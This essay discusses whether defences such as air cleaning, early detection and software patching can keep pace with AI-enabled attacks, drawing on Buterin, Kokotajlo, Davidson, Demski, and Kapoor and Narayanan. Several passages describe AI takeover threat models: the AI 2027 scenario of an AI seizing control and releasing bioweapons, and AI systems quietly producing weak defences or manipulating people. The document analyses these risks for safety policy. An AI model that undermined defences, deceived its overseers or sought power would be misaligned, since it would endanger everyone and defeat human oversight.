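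Surveillance could be less intrusive than the cameras Bostrom imagined around everyone's neck. Barnett and Scher suggest that checking orders for synthetic DNA could reduce some biological risks at little cost. They also think AI monitors could protect privacy if operators wiped the monitors' memories. But they prefer an international agreement that would let governments halt dangerous AI development altogether.

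Even if the defences come late, little harm may result. In early October, Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. By then, GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and there was little public evidence of new harm. Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. An intruder with a working attack on the Firefox browser, for example, still has to get people to visit a malicious website.

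Then a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, called "Black October", overstretched emergency security teams. At the end of the month, Lambert still largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous. The trouble had so far mostly affected companies that run large digital products, and public infrastructure had kept working.

Two months without a serious attack are weak evidence in any case. If such attacks happened once a year on average, there would be an 85 per cent chance of seeing none in two months. A government could also mistake this luck for effective defence, and might then cut spending on defences it would soon need.

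### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

If AI makes attacks easier, it might also make defences much faster to install. Vitalik Buterin made this argument in response to *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others. In the scenario's pessimistic ending, an AI called Consensus-1 takes control of the world and in 2030 kills almost everyone with biological weapons that spread unnoticed.

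In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the scenario's leading AI becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defences hardly improve. That is hard to reconcile with the scenario's own forecast that medicine will have cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He acknowledges that people are slow and that many government offices still run on paper, but argues that if the leading AI could cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to "install a bunch of sensors and lamps and filters in our buildings".

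Buterin estimates that better air might cut transmission by a factor of four, tests that tell people at once when they are infected by a factor of three, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would reduce transmission 18-fold, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. Sequencing would make it hard for a weapon to spread undetected. Defences that didn't save everyone could still be useful, because an AI that already held a powerful position might decide not to risk an attack with a high chance of partly failing.

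He sets three conditions for this to work on a large scale:

- Local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control have to run physical security, including defence against disease.
- Consensus-1 must not be able to hack everyone's defences at once.
- It must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

He thinks the first could go either way and pessimists give up on the other two too easily. In the short term, an attacker with exclusive access to an AI that is very good at finding bugs would find many flaws. But developers with similar tools could find the flaws before releasing their software. People could also use their own AI to warn them when another AI was manipulating them. Getting this to everyone in time would be hard, but politicians and officials could have it sooner.

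Buterin still wants to slow the development of superintelligent AI, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware. He also wants capable AI to spread widely enough that nobody gets far ahead. He writes that defence should mostly "armor the sheep" and rely less on hunting down all the wolves. He calls both his own arguments and the scenario he is criticising speculative.

The 18-fold reduction depends on nearly complete coverage. If each of the three measures reached only half of the people or places that mattered, better air would cut transmission by a factor of 1.6, testing by 1.5 and the immune boost by 1.2. Together they would cut it by a factor of about 2.9, which could stop a virus like the original SARS-CoV-2 but not measles.

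### Who would build the defences

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that a friendly AI working with a technology company could deploy countermeasures quickly enough, and that slower AI development would allow more time. But he doubts that there would be a friendly rival. In his scenario, the leading companies merge with their competitors or crush them, and none has learned to make AI trustworthy. Even a trustworthy AI would probably lose if it were six months behind.

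Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, thinks six months might not matter, because rolling out physical infrastructure and taking over the world would both take years. His argument is persuasive if the attacker needs factories and an army of robots, but less so for a cyberattack or an engineered virus, where the attacker needs very little equipment while the defenders have to equip millions of rooms.

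The AI safety researcher Abram Demski points out that in this scenario the defences would come from AI. If the best systems were all on the same side, they could fail to produce the defences that might stop them, or produce poor versions. Davidson suggests asking human experts for their own list of the 50 most promising defences, so that people would notice if the AI left out a good one. Kokotajlo replies that people would disagree about whether an omission was suspicious, and that the AI could fund plenty of impressive projects while neglecting the few that mattered.

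These objections are weaker when the danger comes from people misusing AI. In a defensive-diffusion scenario, honest people have access to many models, and nothing suggests that all of those models are secretly working together.

Kokotajlo also challenged Buterin to write his own scenario, predicting that he would struggle to explain who builds and deploys the defences, and when. Kokotajlo was thinking of tools that protect people from manipulation, but the question also applies to air filters. Even if a second-strongest AI could install them, somebody would still have to order them. Buterin himself wrote in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that maximising profit would not automatically lead to the technologies the world needs.

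Kokotajlo's position on armour is closer to Bostrom's. Giving everyone body armour isn't practical, so society deals with murder mostly by catching murderers. He would therefore decide case by case.

In 2025, Kokotajlo agreed that building one dominant AI was not the only way forward. His team has since published a positive roadmap of its own, which Scott Alexander presented in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In *Contra Scott on SURA* (November 2026), Buterin argued against a plan in which well-meaning companies race ahead and use their lead to make AI safe.

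### Costs that AI may not lower

Buterin's argument is strongest if AI becomes able to install equipment at about the same time as it becomes able to cause harm. So far, the harmful abilities seem to be coming first. Open-weight models can already find software flaws, but none can fit a lamp to a classroom ceiling. The exposed period could therefore begin years before robots can help end it.

AI can already reduce the cost of finding flaws, drafting patches, analysing sewage samples and planning a building's ventilation. Later it might make equipment cheaper by running factories. It is less likely to remove the need for a permit, a school board vote or consent from the people who use the building. Some of these steps protect people from bad equipment and careless installers, so removing them would do some harm.

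A school might need 18 months to clean its air: three for design, nine for approval, three for delivery and three for installation. If AI makes design almost instant and halves the time for delivery and installation, the project still takes 12 months. If everything except approval became instant, it would take nine.

Lower costs can sometimes solve the funding problem without a subsidy. In the earlier example, air cleaning cost a building's owner 10,000 a year and was worth 7,500 to the owner. If AI reduced the cost by 30 per cent, to 7,000, the owner would buy the equipment even though most of the benefit would still go to others. But an owner who gained 2,000 would still refuse. Early detection would still need public or charitable money, however cheap it became.

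### Other reasons the scenario could fail

Barnett and Scher think Buterin's approach will probably fail because the defences won't work well enough. A society that lets dangerous capabilities spread has to defend against every kind of weapon that could cause a catastrophe, and they expect some weapons, especially biological ones, to be much easier to make than to stop. They accept that investing in defence might avoid some of the risks, and that controlling the supply of dangerous materials would make it more likely to succeed.

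Their standard is so demanding that a defence that stopped half of all attempted catastrophes would fall short of it, though it could save millions of lives. If someone made an attempt every ten years on average, such a defence would let one succeed about every 20 years, which is too often to count as containment when the damage is on the scale that worries Bostrom. Their pessimism about biology is more a judgement than a demonstrated result, though the care-home trials give no reason to dismiss it.

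Poor effectiveness and poor funding can also combine. Suppose air cleaning covers 20 per cent of settings and prevents 30 per cent of transmission in them, so it prevents 6 per cent overall. Doubling either coverage or effectiveness raises this to 12 per cent, and doubling both raises it to 24 per cent. Someone disappointed by the 6 per cent could reasonably blame either the budget or the equipment.

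Missing evidence and standards are a different problem from missing money, but the two are connected, because a delay that looks like caution can result from an earlier failure to fund research. Suppose the 72 months for air cleaning consist of 36 months of trials followed by 36 months of installation. A larger installation budget in month 0 would achieve nothing for three years, unless the government was willing to buy equipment before it knew the results. If somebody had paid for the trials three years before month 0, coverage would arrive in month 36 and the exposed period would be 28 months instead of 64.

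Inertia is harder to explain by a lack of money. Changing a factory password costs almost nothing, and Equifax could easily have afforded to patch the application it missed. Kapoor and Narayanan would also point to the difficulty of getting many independent decision-makers to work together. A bigger budget would help those who are willing to act but short of money, though it would do little about an agency that leaves its grants unspent.

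In the air-cleaning example, 28 months of exposure remain even with good evidence, enough money and willing owners, because nobody could equip a country's buildings in the eight months before wide access. To avoid any exposed period, the work would have to start well before anyone could point to a dangerous model.

### A short buffer as a reason to hurry

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if restrictions can delay wide access to AI capabilities by only a few months, the urgent priority is to invest in resilience before those capabilities spread.

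A shorter buffer before widespread access makes speed more valuable for a larger number of defences, as long as there is some way to speed them up. If access comes in month 30 and patches in month 20, there is no exposed period to shorten, so finishing the patches a month earlier doesn't reduce exposure. If access comes in month 8 instead, every month saved means one month less exposure. A shorter buffer also favours measures that can help within months, such as separating a utility's networks, over those that take a decade.

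The same arithmetic gives some support to limited delays in releasing models. Delaying access by a month takes a month off every exposed period, whereas a faster patching programme shortens only one. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders more time. They object to making restriction the main defence. A single technical breakthrough could make a restricted capability easy for anyone to obtain, and the damage would be much greater if governments had relied on the restriction and left their hospitals and power grids unprotected.
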